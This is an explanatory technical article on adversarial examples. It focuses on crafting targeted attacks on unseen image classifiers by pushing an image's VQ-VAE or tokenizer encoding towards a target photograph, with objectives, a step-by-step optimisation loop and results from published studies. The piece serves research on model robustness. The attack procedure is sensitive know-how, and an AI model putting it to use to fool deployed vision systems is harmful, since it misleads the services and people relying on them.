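# Targeted black-box attacks on image classifiers through a VQ-VAE's latent space

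## Adversarial examples, black-box access and gradient-based attacks

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the original content. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took a photograph that the commercial service Clarifai correctly tagged as a pug and altered it, with "sea lion" as the target label. Clarifai's tags for the altered photograph included "sea seal" and "ocean". The attackers worked out the alteration on their own copies of public networks, without knowing Clarifai's model or its training images.

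A VQ-VAE is an autoencoder that compresses an image into a grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and rebuilds the image from those entries. To try to make a classifier assign an image to a chosen class, the attacker alters the image until the VQ-VAE's encoder gives it nearly the same code as a picture of that class. The attacker then submits the altered image to the classifier, which they have never seen. The parts of this method come from separate lines of work, and the closest published experiments each lack at least one of them.

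### What counts as success

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a classifier as a function F that maps an image x to a list of probabilities, one for each class. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits, Z(x), into probabilities that add up to 1. The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

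The attacker replaces x with a similar image x′. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) is any label other than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains a well-known untargeted example, in which GoogLeNet classifies an altered image of a panda as a gibbon. The attack pushed the image away from its correct label without specifying "gibbon" as the target.

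The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. Many papers instead report the classifier's remaining accuracy. For an untargeted attack, the ASR is 100% minus that accuracy if the classifier got every image right before the attack. Otherwise, some of the errors didn't require an attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that against a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attacker who accepts the easiest wrong label doesn't need to change 20% of the images. Remaining accuracy also doesn't show which wrong labels the classifier gave, so it cannot replace a targeted ASR.

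### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ first of all in how much access they need, and it helps to go from most to least.

An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's architecture and weights, so they can compute gradients. These show, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower a given score.

With score queries, the attacker cannot see the classifier's weights but can submit images and read the probabilities or logits it returns. Square Attack, for instance, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that move the scores closer to a misclassification. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) allow it 5,000 queries per run.

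Label-only queries give the attacker less information because the service returns only the top label. The attacker has to probe for the boundary where that label changes.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they have, and hopes that it also works on the classifier they cannot inspect. Some attackers first query the hidden classifier to train a surrogate that imitates it. Liu and colleagues instead used public networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

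The no-box setting is the most restrictive. The attacker cannot query the classifier and has no access to its weights or training data. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) also deny the attacker any model pretrained on a large dataset and allow a few dozen images at most.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses "black-box" only for attackers who can observe the model's outputs. A wider definition is more useful here, in which an attack is black-box if the attacker cannot see the classifier's weights or gradients. This covers every level of access below white-box.

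An attack that uses only a public autoencoder is a transfer attack whose surrogate, unusually, has no labels or logits. It sends no queries to the classifier and doesn't need its weights, so it meets the ordinary definition of no-box as long as the attacker does not have the classifier's training data. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, because someone else has already trained the autoencoder on a large collection of images. The ordinary definition is harder to apply if the autoencoder and the hidden classifier were both trained on ImageNet, because the attacker then has a model shaped by the classifier's training images but not the images themselves.

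Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with autoencoders as surrogates, but their attack was untargeted and they trained each autoencoder from scratch on at most 20 images. Training only for reconstruction produced weaker attacks. Eight ImageNet classifiers averaged 57.8% accuracy on adversarial examples computed on an autoencoder trained only to reproduce its input, and 33.9% when the autoencoder was trained to output a fixed representative picture for each of two classes. Some information about classes therefore seems to help considerably, and a standard VQ-VAE does not get it from labels.

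### How much the image may change

Without a limit on the alteration, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could submit a photograph of a sea lion. Attacks therefore usually cap the distance between x and x′ at a perturbation budget, ε, and most measure that distance in one of two ways.

The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. It can stay small even when many pixels change slightly. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many values change.

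Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows each red, green and blue value to change by at most 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. At 16/255 the limit is 16 steps, or about 6%. In their main tests, Croce and Hein use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

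There is no simple conversion between L∞ and L2 budgets. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12, whereas the L2 budget Croce and Hein use for ImageNet is 3.

The attack changed the pug image far more than any of these budgets allows. Liu and colleagues measured the root-mean-square change per value. For the targeted images they sent to Clarifai, it averaged about 24 steps out of 255 with one surrogate and about 31 with four, whereas a 16/255 budget caps it at 16. A person still recognises the dog, but the noise is visible, unlike in the panda picture, and success rates at such different budgets are hard to compare.

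### Gradient-based attacks with a chosen target

Three white-box attacks recur throughout the literature, and attackers also run them on surrogates. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step. Its targeted form is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

Here L(x, t) is the classifier's loss for the target label t, normally the cross-entropy −log F(x)ₜ, which is small when the classifier gives t a high probability. The gradient ∇ₓ is taken with respect to the pixel values, and "sign" reduces each of its components to +1 or −1. Each pixel value therefore moves by the full budget ε in the direction that makes t more likely, and is then clipped to stay between 0 and 1. The original, untargeted form has a plus sign and the correct label y in place of t, so that the loss for the correct label goes up. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*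 (2019) describes the targeted version as one step of gradient descent towards the point within the budget where the loss for t is lowest.

Such small steps can matter because their effects add up across the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output increases by ε·m·n. The L∞ distance is ε regardless of n, which is in the tens or hundreds of thousands for a photograph.

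Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, t)) )

The index k counts the steps, α is the step size, which is normally smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the untargeted form, with a plus sign and y. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, found that the final losses were close together, and conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture concerns attackers who have the classifier's gradients and does not address how well the resulting images transfer.

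Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round. Their L2 attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that produces the target label:

minimise over w: ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distance. The function f compares the highest logit among the other classes with the logit of t, and it is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than t. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the distance, and a binary search finds a small value of c for which the attack still succeeds. The margin κ controls the confidence of the misclassification. At κ = 0 the attack stops raising the logit of t relative to the others once it equals the highest of them, while a larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ. The variable w keeps pixel values valid, since tanh lies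 between −1 and 1 and x′ therefore always lies between 0 and 1.

Croce and Hein found that plain PGD often overstates a model's robustness, partly because its user has to pick a step size. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) halves the step size whenever progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far, which leaves only the number of iterations to choose. Their AutoAttack runs Square Attack, FAB (which looks for the smallest label-changing perturbation) and two versions of APGD, all with fixed settings, and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 defended models. Two of the four attacks target particular labels, nine per image, but any wrong label counts as a success. AutoAttack scores therefore measure untargeted robustness, and a model that does badly on them may still resist an attacker who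 needs one particular label, such as "sea lion".

### One label out of a thousand

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce one specific wrong label. Some wrong labels are also very close to the correct one. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two similar breeds with separate labels. An attack that makes the classifier mistake one for the other achieves very little, but it counts as an untargeted success.

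Carlini and Wagner measured how much distortion different target labels require on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with only ten classes. With white-box access and one of their best loss functions, all the attacks succeeded, and the average L2 change was 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. A chosen label generally requires more distortion than the easiest one, but an attacker who can follow the classifier's gradients for long enough generally succeeds.

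A single gradient step often fails to produce the target label. Liu and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph and mapped the labels that five networks gave to images on a plane around it, with one axis along a gradient direction and the other along a random direction. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane. Most possible targets were therefore absent, which helps explain why targeted FGSM usually failed even against the network used to compute the gradient.

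Targeted attacks are harder without the classifier's gradients. When Liu and colleagues optimised targeted images on one network, that network gave the chosen label every time, but the other four gave it at most 4% of the time. An attack that computes everything on an autoencoder faces many of the same difficulties.

### The method in outline

The idea of aiming at an image rather than a label is older than its use with a VQ-VAE. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an attack by Sabour and colleagues that alters a source image until its activations in a hidden layer of the classifier resemble those of a target image, while an L∞ budget limits the change. That attack is white-box, because the hidden layer belongs to the classifier under attack. The VQ-VAE version puts a public encoder E in its place. One simple way to write the objective is

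minimise over x′: ‖E(x′) − E(xₜ)‖₂² + λ · d(x, x′)

where x is the source image, xₜ the target image, d a measure of visible difference and λ the weight the attacker gives it. The hidden classifier appears nowhere in the formula. Whether it will return the target's label is something the attacker learns only after the work is finished. The procedure has four steps.

1. Encode both images. The attacker runs the source image and a picture of the desired class through the encoder and keeps the pre-quantisation embeddings, the continuous vectors that come out before the codebook lookup.
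2. Measure the latent gap, the distance between the two sets of vectors.
3. Change the source image to close it. The attacker has the encoder's weights, so they can compute how each pixel affects the gap and take many small steps, much as in PGD.
4. Penalise visible change. At every step a second term, typically the learned perceptual distance LPIPS, pulls the image back towards the original, so that a person who looks at the result still sees the pug.

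## What the VQ-VAE encoder computes

The attack starts from two sets of vectors, one for the pug and one for the sea lion, and every later step depends on the information the encoder has stored in them. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE as a way to compress images, speech and video without labels.

### One photograph through the model

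The ImageNet model takes a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, which is 49,152 numbers at three colour values per pixel. Its encoder is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the picture and outputs a 32 by 32 grid with one vector at each position. These 1,024 vectors are the pre-quantisation embeddings.

Each vector depends mainly on the part of the picture near its position. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, van den Oord and colleagues describe an encoder with two layers that each halve the width and height, followed by two blocks of further filters, so each vector can depend on a window of at most 26 by 26 pixels. In a 128 by 128 photograph, such a window might contain the pug's eye or ear but not the whole dog.

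Next comes the lookup, in a codebook of 512 vectors, called codes, which all positions share:

z_q = eₖ, where k = argminⱼ ‖z_e − eⱼ‖₂

Here z_e is the embedding at one position, eⱼ is code number j, and z_q is the code closest to z_e. The index k is the token for that position. There are 512 (2⁹) possible tokens, so each takes 9 bits, and the whole grid takes 9,216 bits. The original photograph takes 393,216 bits, about 43 times as many.

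The decoder, a second convolutional network, receives only the codes. Its published reconstructions are slightly blurry but otherwise close to the originals.

The attack needs only the encoder. The lookup and the decoder still matter, because they determined what the encoder learned during training.

### Three losses and a copied gradient

Van den Oord and colleagues train all the parts together by minimising a sum of three terms. With squared error as the measure of reconstruction, the sum for one position is

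L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z_e] − e‖² + β‖z_e − sg[e]‖²

where x is the image, x̂ its reconstruction and e the code that the lookup selected. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient" and tells the training procedure to treat whatever is in the brackets as a constant. With a whole grid of positions, the model averages the last two terms over the grid.

The reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², trains the decoder and the encoder. It is small when the rebuilt image matches the original.

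The codebook loss, ‖sg[z_e] − e‖², trains only the codes. It pulls each code towards the embeddings assigned to it, much as k-means moves a cluster's centre to the average of its members. An alternative is to drop this loss and set each code to a moving average of those embeddings.

The commitment loss, β‖z_e − sg[e]‖², trains only the encoder and pulls each embedding towards its code. Without it, the embeddings could keep growing if the codes trained more slowly than the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that results hardly varied for β between 0.1 and 2.0.

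Apart from the factor β, the codebook and commitment losses always have the same value. Minimizing the codebook loss moves the code toward the embedding, while minimizing the commitment loss moves the embedding toward the code.

The lookup prevents the encoder from getting a usable gradient from the reconstruction loss. Training improves the encoder by using this gradient, which measures how a small change in an embedding would affect the loss. A small change usually leaves the embedding with the same code, so the reconstruction doesn't change and the gradient is zero. At the boundary between two codes, the output jumps and no gradient exists. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, write out the full chain of derivatives from a classifier's loss back to the pixels, and the lookup is the only link without a usable derivative.

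The usual remedy is the straight-through gradient, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input unchanged to the encoder's output, as if the lookup were not there. This is possible because codes and embeddings have the same number of dimensions.

Suppose a codebook has two codes, (0, 0) and (1, 0). An embedding at (0.45, 0) is closer to (0, 0), so the decoder receives (0, 0). If a larger first coordinate would improve the reconstruction, the copied gradient increases the embedding's first coordinate, and once it passes 0.5 the decoder receives (1, 0). The gradient is only approximate, because it is computed at (0, 0) but applied at (0.45, 0). *Variable-rate discrete representation learning*, a 2021 paper on compressing speech, describes such gradients as biased but effective.

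### What later designs changed

Researchers now usually call these models image tokenizers, and the experiments closest to the attack use recent ones. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues attacked three tokenizers, TiTok, UniTok and FlexTok, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (February 2026), which they describe as the first study of its subject. All three descend from the VQ-VAE, partly through an earlier model, VQGAN.

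VQGAN mainly changed the reconstruction loss. In *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) replaced squared pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares a network's internal activations for the original image and its reconstruction. They also added a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish patches of reconstructions from patches of real photographs. These changes let the model compress images further and still reconstruct them convincingly, usually with 1,024 codes and a 16 by 16 grid. VQGAN also has an attention layer that combines information from the whole image, so changing any pixel can affect every vector.

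TiTok, introduced in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber and colleagues, 2024), represents an image as a list of vectors instead of a grid. It cuts the image into patches, adds a short list of extra vectors, and runs everything through a transformer, a network in which all the vectors exchange information. It keeps only the extra vectors. As few as 32 tokens can represent a 256 by 256 image, while earlier tokenizers needed 256 or 1,024. The main attack experiments use TiTok-BL128, which turns the image's 196,608 colour values into 128 embeddings of 64 numbers each and picks a code for each embedding from a codebook of 8,192.

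How latent vectors relate to positions in the image affects latent alignment. In a grid, the top-left vector describes the top-left of the image, so two encodings are close only if similar things appear in similar places. A TiTok vector, by contrast, can describe any region in the image.

TiTok's training is also less direct. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the tokens that a trained VQGAN assigns to the same image. An optional second stage trains only the decoder, using pixels. The encoder therefore learns from the codes of another tokenizer, which was itself trained to reconstruct images.

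UniTok adds captions to training, combining reconstruction with a contrastive loss that brings an image's encoding close to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. According to *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), a survey of visual coding, these two goals had interfered with each other in an earlier model. To address this, UniTok splits each embedding into parts and gives each part its own codebook. It has eight codebooks of 4,096 codes each and was trained on 1.28 billion image-text pairs.

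*FlexTok* (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed rounding instead of a learned codebook, so it isn't strictly a VQ-VAE. It reduces each embedding to six numbers and rounds each number to one of five or eight levels, which gives 64,000 combinations. An image becomes an ordered list of 1 to 256 tokens. During training, the end of the list is randomly cut off, so the first tokens come to carry the main content and later ones add detail. The encoder works on the output of another autoencoder instead of on pixels, so an attacker has to compute gradients through both.

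The straight-through gradient has remained in use through many of these changes. The more recent tokenizer in *WinTok* (2026) still uses it, along with UniTok's multiple codebooks.

### Why the attack measures distance before the lookup

In the toy codebook, the boundary between the two codes lies at 0.5 on the first axis. Moving an embedding from 0.45 to 0.55 changes its token, but moving it four times as far, from 0.05 to 0.45, does not. The lookup is piecewise constant, meaning that every embedding in the region around a code gives the same output. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this property as a defence.

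The lookup is a nuisance for an attacker because it can hide progress. Suppose the source image's embedding is at (0.05, 0) and the target image's is at (0.55, 0). Before the lookup, the gap between them is 0.50, and it shrinks with every step the source embedding takes to the right. After the lookup, the gap stays at 1 until the source embedding crosses 0.5, nine-tenths of the way to the target, and then drops to zero.

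Comparing the indices themselves would be worse, because an index is only a position in a list. Code 17 need not resemble code 18 any more than it resembles code 400. FlexTok is a partial exception, since its levels are in order along each of the six axes. If the attacker compares the encoder's outputs before the lookup, ordinary gradients run from the distance back to the pixels, and the attacker doesn't need the codebook.

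Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. Their main attack is untargeted, although they also tried aiming at a target image. It looks for the change δ, within an L∞ budget, that moves the embeddings as far as possible from where they started:

maximise over δ: Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here hᵢ is the pre-quantisation embedding of token i. Three variants, tested for comparison, use the code instead of the embedding for the altered image, the original image or both. The classifiers were FuseLIP-S and FuseLIP-B, which take TiTok tokens as input and choose the class whose name best fits the image. The images came from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, on which the two models score 86.0% and 93.6% without an attack.

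The table shows percentage accuracy after 100 steps of APGD, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. It follows the paper's formulas because the text beside them swaps the two mixed variants.

| Altered image measured | Original image measured | FuseLIP-S, 2/255 | FuseLIP-S, 4/255 | FuseLIP-S, 8/255 | FuseLIP-B, 2/255 | FuseLIP-B, 4/255 | FuseLIP-B, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before lookup | before lookup | 70.7 | 37.8 | 16.1 | 70.5 | 37.6 | 20.1 |
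| before lookup | after lookup | 70.6 | 39.7 | 17.0 | 71.1 | 42.1 | 21.0 |
| after lookup | before lookup | 76.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 78.6 | 46.9 | 22.0 |
| after lookup | after lookup | 76.1 | 50.2 | 21.7 | 77.2 | 49.0 | 22.2 |

Using embeddings for both images works best in five of the six columns and is 0.1 points behind in the other. Most of the benefit comes from measuring the altered image before the lookup, and how the attacker measures the original matters less. At 8/255, all four variants are fairly close.

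Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the gap to the value of the loss, which APGD uses to decide which altered image to keep. They say all four variants have the same gradient information because they copy gradients straight through the lookup. That doesn't seem quite right, because the gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the difference between the two vectors, so replacing an embedding with its code also changes the gradient. If an embedding in the toy codebook has moved from 0.05 to 0.45, the difference is 0.40 before the lookup and zero after it, and a zero difference gives the attack no direction to follow.

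These tests are about the choice of loss and not about transfer, since the attacker had the same encoder that the classifier used.

### Changed tokens are not enough

At a budget of 4/255, the number of tokens an attack changed was a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted the changed tokens for 500 ImageNet images, again with the untargeted attack on the two FuseLIP models. Successful attacks changed about 127 of the 128 tokens on average, while attacks that failed to change the label changed 125.4 on FuseLIP-S and 126.0 on FuseLIP-B.

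The counts are less uniform at 2/255. Failed attacks changed 118.3 tokens on FuseLIP-B but only 76.8 on FuseLIP-S, where successful attacks changed 124.5. The number of changed tokens is therefore somewhat related to success, but changing nearly every token doesn't guarantee it. One likely reason is that many of the codebook's 8,192 entries are similar, so a new token can represent almost the same content as the old one.

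The count is even less informative for a targeted attack, because the attacker needs to move the encoding towards one particular image. And unlike FuseLIP, the hidden classifier in the VQ-VAE attack normally takes pixels as input and doesn't use the tokens.

### What the training rewards

None of the three VQ-VAE losses uses class labels. The encoder is trained so that the decoder can reconstruct the image, which requires its output to preserve colours, textures and layout. Training does not reward it for placing two images of pugs close together in latent space or for separating pugs from sea lions.

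The codes still carry some information about content. When van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on speech, they could correctly predict which of 41 phonemes was being spoken from a single token 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. Compression may also help the encoder capture content. Yu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a single-layer classifier, on TiTok's frozen features, and its accuracy rose as they reduced the number of tokens.

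But adding a loss that targets meaning directly makes a much larger difference. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) compares UniTok with and without its semantic loss. On ImageNet, a linear probe reached 15.4% accuracy without that loss and 59.4% with it. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the reconstruction-only encoder does hold some class information, but a linear classifier can't recover much of it. The semantic loss made reconstruction slightly worse, raising rFID, a measure of how far reconstructions differ statistically from real images, from 1.86 to 2.23.

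With such an encoder, an attacker who brings the pug's encoding close to the sea lion's may therefore be matching wet grey skin and a pale background more than the features that lead a classifier to predict "sea lion".

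## Moving the image's encoding towards the target's

The encoder has no output for "sea lion", so the attacker has to aim at the encoding of one particular photograph of a sea lion, pale background included. Written out embedding by embedding, the objective is

minimise over δ: Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(xₜ)‖₂² + λ · d(x + δ, x)

This is the objective from the outline, where δ is the change to the source image and hᵢ is the embedding of token i before the lookup. The sum is the latent gap, and λ determines how much of that gap the attacker leaves so that the image still looks like a pug.

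Compression helps the attacker. With TiTok-BL128, an image has 24 colour values for every number the attacker has to match, so a great many images should share nearly the same encoding. The attacker still has to search for one that looks like the pug, and such an image may not exist.

### The loop, step by step

The attacker scales both photographs to the encoder's input size, then encodes the target and stores its embeddings, which stay fixed. The change δ starts at zero.

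Each pass begins by running the current image, x + δ, through the encoder. The attacker subtracts the stored embeddings from the new ones, adds up the squared differences to get the latent gap, and adds λ times the perceptual distance from the original. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of this total for every colour value. For the latent gap, the gradient is

2 Jᵀ ( E(x + δ) − E(xₜ) )

where E(x) is all the embeddings of x in one long vector, and J is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the encoding responds to each colour value. The bracket contains the remaining error in the encoding, and Jᵀ translates it into changes to pixels.

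The perceptual term has no effect on the first pass, because the altered image is still identical to the original and the distance between them is at its minimum. As the altered image moves away from the original, the term pulls it back more strongly.

The attacker takes a small step against the gradient, clips the colour values to the valid range, clips δ to the L∞ budget if there is one, and starts the next pass. The loop can run for hundreds or thousands of passes, since J changes whenever the image does. At the end, the attacker rounds each colour value to a whole number out of 255, as ordinary image files require, and encodes the result again to check that the gap is still small.

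Choosing λ is awkward for an attacker who cannot query the classifier. Carlini and Wagner could run a binary search on their constant c because they could check after each run whether the classifier gave the target label. Without that check, the attacker can measure the latent gap and look at the picture, but can't tell from either when to stop adjusting λ.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder returns (x₁, 10·x₂), so it is ten times as sensitive to the second pixel as to the first. The source image (0.5, 0.5) is encoded as (0.5, 5), and the target (0.9, 0.6) as (0.9, 6). The encodings differ mostly in the second number, even though the images differ mostly in the first pixel.

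With squared pixel distance standing in for the perceptual term, the attacker minimises

(δ₁ − 0.4)² + (10·δ₂ − 1)² + λ(δ₁² + δ₂²)

Setting the derivative for each pixel to zero gives 2(δ₁ − 0.4) + 2λδ₁ = 0 and 20(10·δ₂ − 1) + 2λδ₂ = 0, so

δ₁ = 0.4/(1 + λ) and δ₂ = 10/(100 + λ)

| λ | δ₁ | δ₂ | Size of the change (L2) | Squared latent gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.412 | 0% |
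| 1 | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.223 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 12.1% |

Without a penalty, the attack turns the source into the target. With a penalty of weight λ, if the encoder multiplies a pixel by s, the attack keeps a share s²/(s² + λ) of that pixel's change. As λ grows, the penalty therefore removes the changes to which the encoder is least sensitive first. At λ = 1, it removes half of the change to the first pixel and 1% of the change to the second. At λ = 10, it removes about nine-tenths of the first change and about a tenth of the second.

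At λ = 10, the attack does very well by the attacker's own measure, since the change is less than a quarter of its original size and still closes 88% of the squared latent gap. But suppose the hidden classifier outputs "target" only when the first pixel exceeds 0.65. The attack then works at λ = 1, where the first pixel reaches 0.70, and fails at λ = 10, where it reaches only 0.536. If the classifier depended on the second pixel instead, with a threshold of 0.55, both attacks would succeed. The attacker cannot use the size of the latent gap to distinguish these cases.

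With an L∞ budget of 0.1 and no penalty, both pixels instead move by 0.1, because nothing discourages a change that barely affects the encoding. The larger change to the first pixel makes the result more visible than at λ = 10, but it may also help against a classifier that depends on that pixel.

### From classifier layers to autoencoders

The idea began with the white-box attack on a classifier's hidden layer mentioned earlier. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) tried this attack on pairs of unrelated photographs, usually letting each colour value change by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. At that limit, they could see no trace of the target photograph in the result.

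Most of the tests used Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, and its layer FC7, which has 4,096 activations. On 100 random pairs, Caffenet never gave the altered image its original label, and in 95% of cases it gave the target image's label. Several other classifiers, each attacked through its own internal layers, gave the target's label in 97% to 100% of cases. The objective doesn't include the label, but two images with nearly the same FC7 activations will usually get the same label because the class scores are computed directly from those activations.

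Earlier layers were much harder to match. At 10 steps, the attack left on average 12% of the original distance at FC7 but 66% at the second convolutional layer. Even at 25 steps, 45% remained at that layer. The original VQ-VAE's encoding may also be hard to match, because its encoder has only a few convolutional layers, although unlike Caffenet's second layer it also compresses the image.

As a shortcut, Sabour and colleagues also tried replacing the network with its linear approximation around the source image, which keeps J constant. This attack never reduced the distance by more than about a fifth, which is a good reason to recompute the gradient on every pass.

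*Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) applied the attack to autoencoders. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has no codebook. Its encoder outputs a normal distribution over latent codes for each image, with a mean and a variance for each latent number. Tabacof and colleagues wanted the decoder to reconstruct a different picture from a slightly altered input. When they tried to match the decoder's output to the target, they only managed to blur the output. They then matched the latent codes, minimising the difference between the altered image's distribution and the target's, plus a constant C times the size of the change to the image. The VQ-VAE attack has the same objective, apart from the perceptual distance and the codebook.

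They ran it on 25 pairs of images, using MNIST digits and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. An autoencoder returns no label to define success, so they tried 100 values of C for each pair and plotted the results. The plots were nearly straight lines, without the sudden drop they had hoped for, where a little more distortion would bring the reconstruction most of the way to the target. Distortions of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstruction almost unchanged, and a close match to the target took heavy distortion. They had also considered limiting the distortion to an imperceptible amount, but found this too restrictive.

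Their comparison with classifiers is more encouraging for the attacker. The target label's score also rose roughly in proportion to the distortion, and the jump appeared only when the classifier turned its scores into probabilities. An attacker who only wants the target label therefore needs to close only enough of the gap to put that label's score ahead of the others. This helps only if closing the gap on the autoencoder raises the target's score on the hidden classifier, which these experiments didn't test.

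At about the same time, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, ran a very similar attack, mostly on a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained together with a discriminator. They compared three ways of making the autoencoder reconstruct a chosen digit: aligning the image's latent code with the target's, matching the decoder's output to the target's reconstruction, and attacking a classifier they trained on the encoder's codes.

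On MNIST, alignment needed the smallest changes, with an average L2 size of 2.96, compared with 3.68 for matching the output and 3.36 for attacking the classifier. It also took about a third as long as matching the output, because it doesn't run the decoder on every pass. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 aligned images produced a convincing zero, compared with about 5 for matching the output. The changes were not subtle, with a root-mean-square size of about 27 steps out of 255 on MNIST and 13 on SVHN.

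To score the MNIST attacks, Kos and colleagues decoded the altered image's code, encoded the reconstruction again, and ran their classifier on this second code. The classifier used the encoder under attack, so a high score means that the autoencoder's reconstruction had turned into the target digit. The score doesn't measure how a separate classifier would label the altered image.

### Targeted tests on discrete tokenizers

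The closest tests on a discrete encoder come from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who also ran a targeted version of their attack on UniTok. They minimised the distance between the pre-lookup embeddings of the altered image and those of a fixed target image. They limited the change with an L∞ budget and used no perceptual term.

In the first test, UniTok supplied the image tokens for a language model that writes captions. With a budget of 4/255 and 2,000 iterations, the attack changed the captions from a still life of fruit to a Samoyed dog, from a train to a panda in a zoo, and from a police officer on a motorcycle to a cyclist near the Eiffel Tower. Each new caption described the target image, although the attack had used only the tokenizer.

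The second test was on classification, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The classifier mislabelled the altered images. When UniTok's decoder reconstructed them, the target image was visible in the reconstructions, and the classifier mislabelled those too. For comparison, Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran a gradient attack on the whole classifier, using a target label instead of a target image. The classifier gave the altered image the target label, but the reconstruction still looked like the original and the classifier labelled it correctly.

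Kos and colleagues had found something similar with the digit 4. Their attack on the classifier made it classify every altered image as a 4, but none of the reconstructions counted as a 4. When they aligned the code with that of a real 4, 76% to 98% of the reconstructions counted as a 4, depending on the source digit. Targeting an image seems to change much more of the encoded content than targeting a label.

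The UniTok results are examples without success rates, so they show that the attack can work but not how often. The caption model and the classifier both took their input from the attacked tokenizer, so the attacker had access to the first stage of the victim's system. Because UniTok was trained partly on captions, aligning two of its encodings probably transfers more meaning than it would on a VQ-VAE trained only for reconstruction.

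*Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) used a perceptual term earlier. Its objective combines feature distance to a guide image, perceptual similarity to the original, and the predictions of the networks under attack. Those networks predict which parts of a picture draw a viewer's attention, and the attacker needs access to them to compute the objective. I know of no experiment that combines alignment on a VQ-VAE, a perceptual term and an unseen classifier, though one may exist.

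### Changing the pixels or changing the code

The attacker could also change the latent code and let the decoder D draw the picture:

minimise over z: ‖z − E(xₜ)‖₂² + λ · d(D(z), x)

The attacker starts the code z at the pug's encoding and submits D(z). In a VQ-VAE, the codebook lookup comes between z and the decoder, so the gradient of the perceptual term needs the straight-through approximation.

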